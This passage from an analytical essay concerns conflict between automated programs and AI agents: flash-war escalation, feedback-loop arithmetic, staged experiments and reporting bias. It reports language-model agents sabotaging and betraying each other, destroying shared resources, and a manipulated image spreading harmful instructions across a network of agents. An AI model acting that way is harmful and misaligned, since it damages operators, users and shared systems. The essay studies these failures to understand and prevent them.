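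Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that each side may feel forced to speed up even if its machines make worse decisions than people, because the slower side could lose. He compared this to the race for speed in financial markets. According to an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, keeping a person involved may only delay escalation unless all sides have a way to stop it.

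How closely programs are linked affects whether their reactions to one another keep growing, and speed affects how soon they become large. Suppose each reaction is g times as large as the one before. If g is 0.9, the reactions never add up to more than ten times the first, however fast they come. If g is 1.1, each reaction is larger than the last. At one reaction a second, they are about 300 times as large as the first after a minute. At one a day, a person has two months to step in before they reach that size.

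A loop therefore grows only if the link is strong enough, and a faster loop gets further before anyone can stop it. The booksellers' prices rose by about 27% a day. If the programs had reacted every second, the price would have passed $23 million in under a minute. The races on the London Stock Exchange each lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second but cost investors very little per trade.

Speed cannot explain why programs clash. Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits about a month apart, and the people who wrote email worms needed hours or days to respond to each other. But Scharre is right that people have fewer chances to correct a mistake that happens fast, and in war they cannot cancel the results the way stock exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash.

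The flash war remains an analogy, since none of the cases here involves opposing weapons escalating a conflict by themselves. According to Scharre, ships and air-defence units have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, but armed forces have rarely used those modes in conflict. In the accidents he mentions, from 2003, the American Patriot system hit friendly forces. These accidents show that automatic weapons can hit the wrong targets, but not that two sides' weapons will escalate a conflict by reacting to each other.

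Scharre illustrates what a person can add with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983. A new warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. A simple program would have applied its rule. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether a language model might do better than such a program, because it could consider the stakes and whether such an attack made sense.

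### What language models change

Unlike Mirai, which competed with other malware for routers, language-model agents can explain their goals, work out a compromise and ask a person to decide. Many of the agents in Anthropic's staged conflict made truces, which no malware in the older record could have done without its operator.

Agents might also be able to read each other's programs before they act. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on what this makes possible. For example, a program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise betray. In Axelrod's game, two copies of this program get 3 points each even if they meet only once, so cooperation no longer depends on meeting again. A player who secretly switches to a program that always betrays gets 1 point, because the other program detects the difference and betrays too.

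But agents may not use these abilities. Anthropic's agents betrayed each other in a prisoner's dilemma even though they could talk. Hammond and colleagues also report a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the agents destroyed the shared resource in nearly half the runs. Newer models would probably do better, but the differences between models in Anthropic's test suggest that being able to talk is not enough for agents to cooperate.

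Using the same model can help agents coordinate, but training copies of it on different rules can undo this. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Each rule for emergency vehicles is sensible, but the two are incompatible because they tell drivers to make way on opposite sides. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

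But similar agents can all go wrong in the same way. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that all ran on the same model. In each round, two agents tried to choose the same word, using only their memory of recent rounds. Once a group had settled on a word, the researchers added agents that always used a different one. They also used equations to work out what would happen in large groups.

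With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some changes could only be made by way of a third word. Testing one agent alone, or one kind of attack, may therefore miss how easily a group changes its behaviour. The result does not mean that a few hostile agents could easily break a truce, because these detours rarely reduced the total effort and the agents had no reason to prefer one word over another.

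Harmful instructions can also spread between agents much as worms spread between computers. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single manipulated image could take over a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size; if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for example, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. Blaster spread because hundreds of thousands of Windows computers had the same flaw, and agents that share a model may also share a weakness.

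In Anthropic's staged conflict, agents started with sabotage whichever model they ran on, so language models seem to change how contests end more than how they begin. An operator can predict more about an agent's behaviour from knowing which model it uses than from knowing only that it uses a language model.

### The contests that nobody recorded

All of these explanations rely on a record that probably greatly overrepresents fights. Miller and Drexler noticed a similar problem in how people think about nature and markets. People remember the birds that clean a crocodile's teeth because such cooperation is unusual, and pay less attention to the many animals the crocodile eats. Newspapers report fraud but not the millions of ordinary purchases made on the same day.

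Suppose automated programs meet 10,000 times and fight in 1% of those meetings. If people publish accounts of half the fights but only one in a thousand peaceful meetings, readers will see about 50 fights and 10 peaceful meetings. About 83% of the published cases will be fights, although the true share is 1%.

Studies that also counted ordinary activity found less conflict than the famous cases suggest. Geiger and Halfaker found little real conflict between Wikipedia's bots, and most devices in the 2018 study of Mirai never switched strains. People mostly learn about peaceful arrangements between AI agents by chance, as when an Anthropic developer described how copies of Claude used text files to divide their work.

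Some fights also go unrecorded, because malware that deletes a rival may leave no evidence, and a company has little reason to announce that its agents sabotaged each other. In addition, researchers design many experiments to provoke failures. The record can therefore show what kinds of contest are possible and how they develop, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often agents will fight.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

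Better evidence would come from comparisons that change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | Possible result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Follow several generations of agents from developers that train against aggression | Aggression returns as customers choose more profitable agents | Competition selects for it |
| Let agents with compatible tasks and one operator share a workspace many times | They hardly ever fight | Operators' conflicting interests cause most fights |
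| Keep the models and tasks the same, but change what agents can do to each other | The amount of damage changes greatly | The rules decide the outcome |
| Slow down every agent while a person watches | The person stops escalations that would otherwise finish too soon | Speed does much of the harm |
| Compare language-model agents with fixed scripts, and copies of one model with mixed groups | The agents settle more conflicts than the scripts, but copies fail together more often than mixed groups | Language models differ in kind but share errors |

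Base's change to its blocks in July 2025 already provides some of this evidence, because it was a natural test of how rules affect bots. The change discouraged many bots from searching widely but hardly reduced the total number of failed attempts.

The explanations can also be true together, so it would help to vary both the model and the rules in one experiment. Suppose researchers test two models, each with and without permission to stop other agents' programs. The first model does damage in 60% of runs with permission and 5% without, while the second does damage in 5% of runs either way. The rules would then matter a great deal for the first model and not at all for the second. An operator who tested both models only without that permission would think them equally safe.
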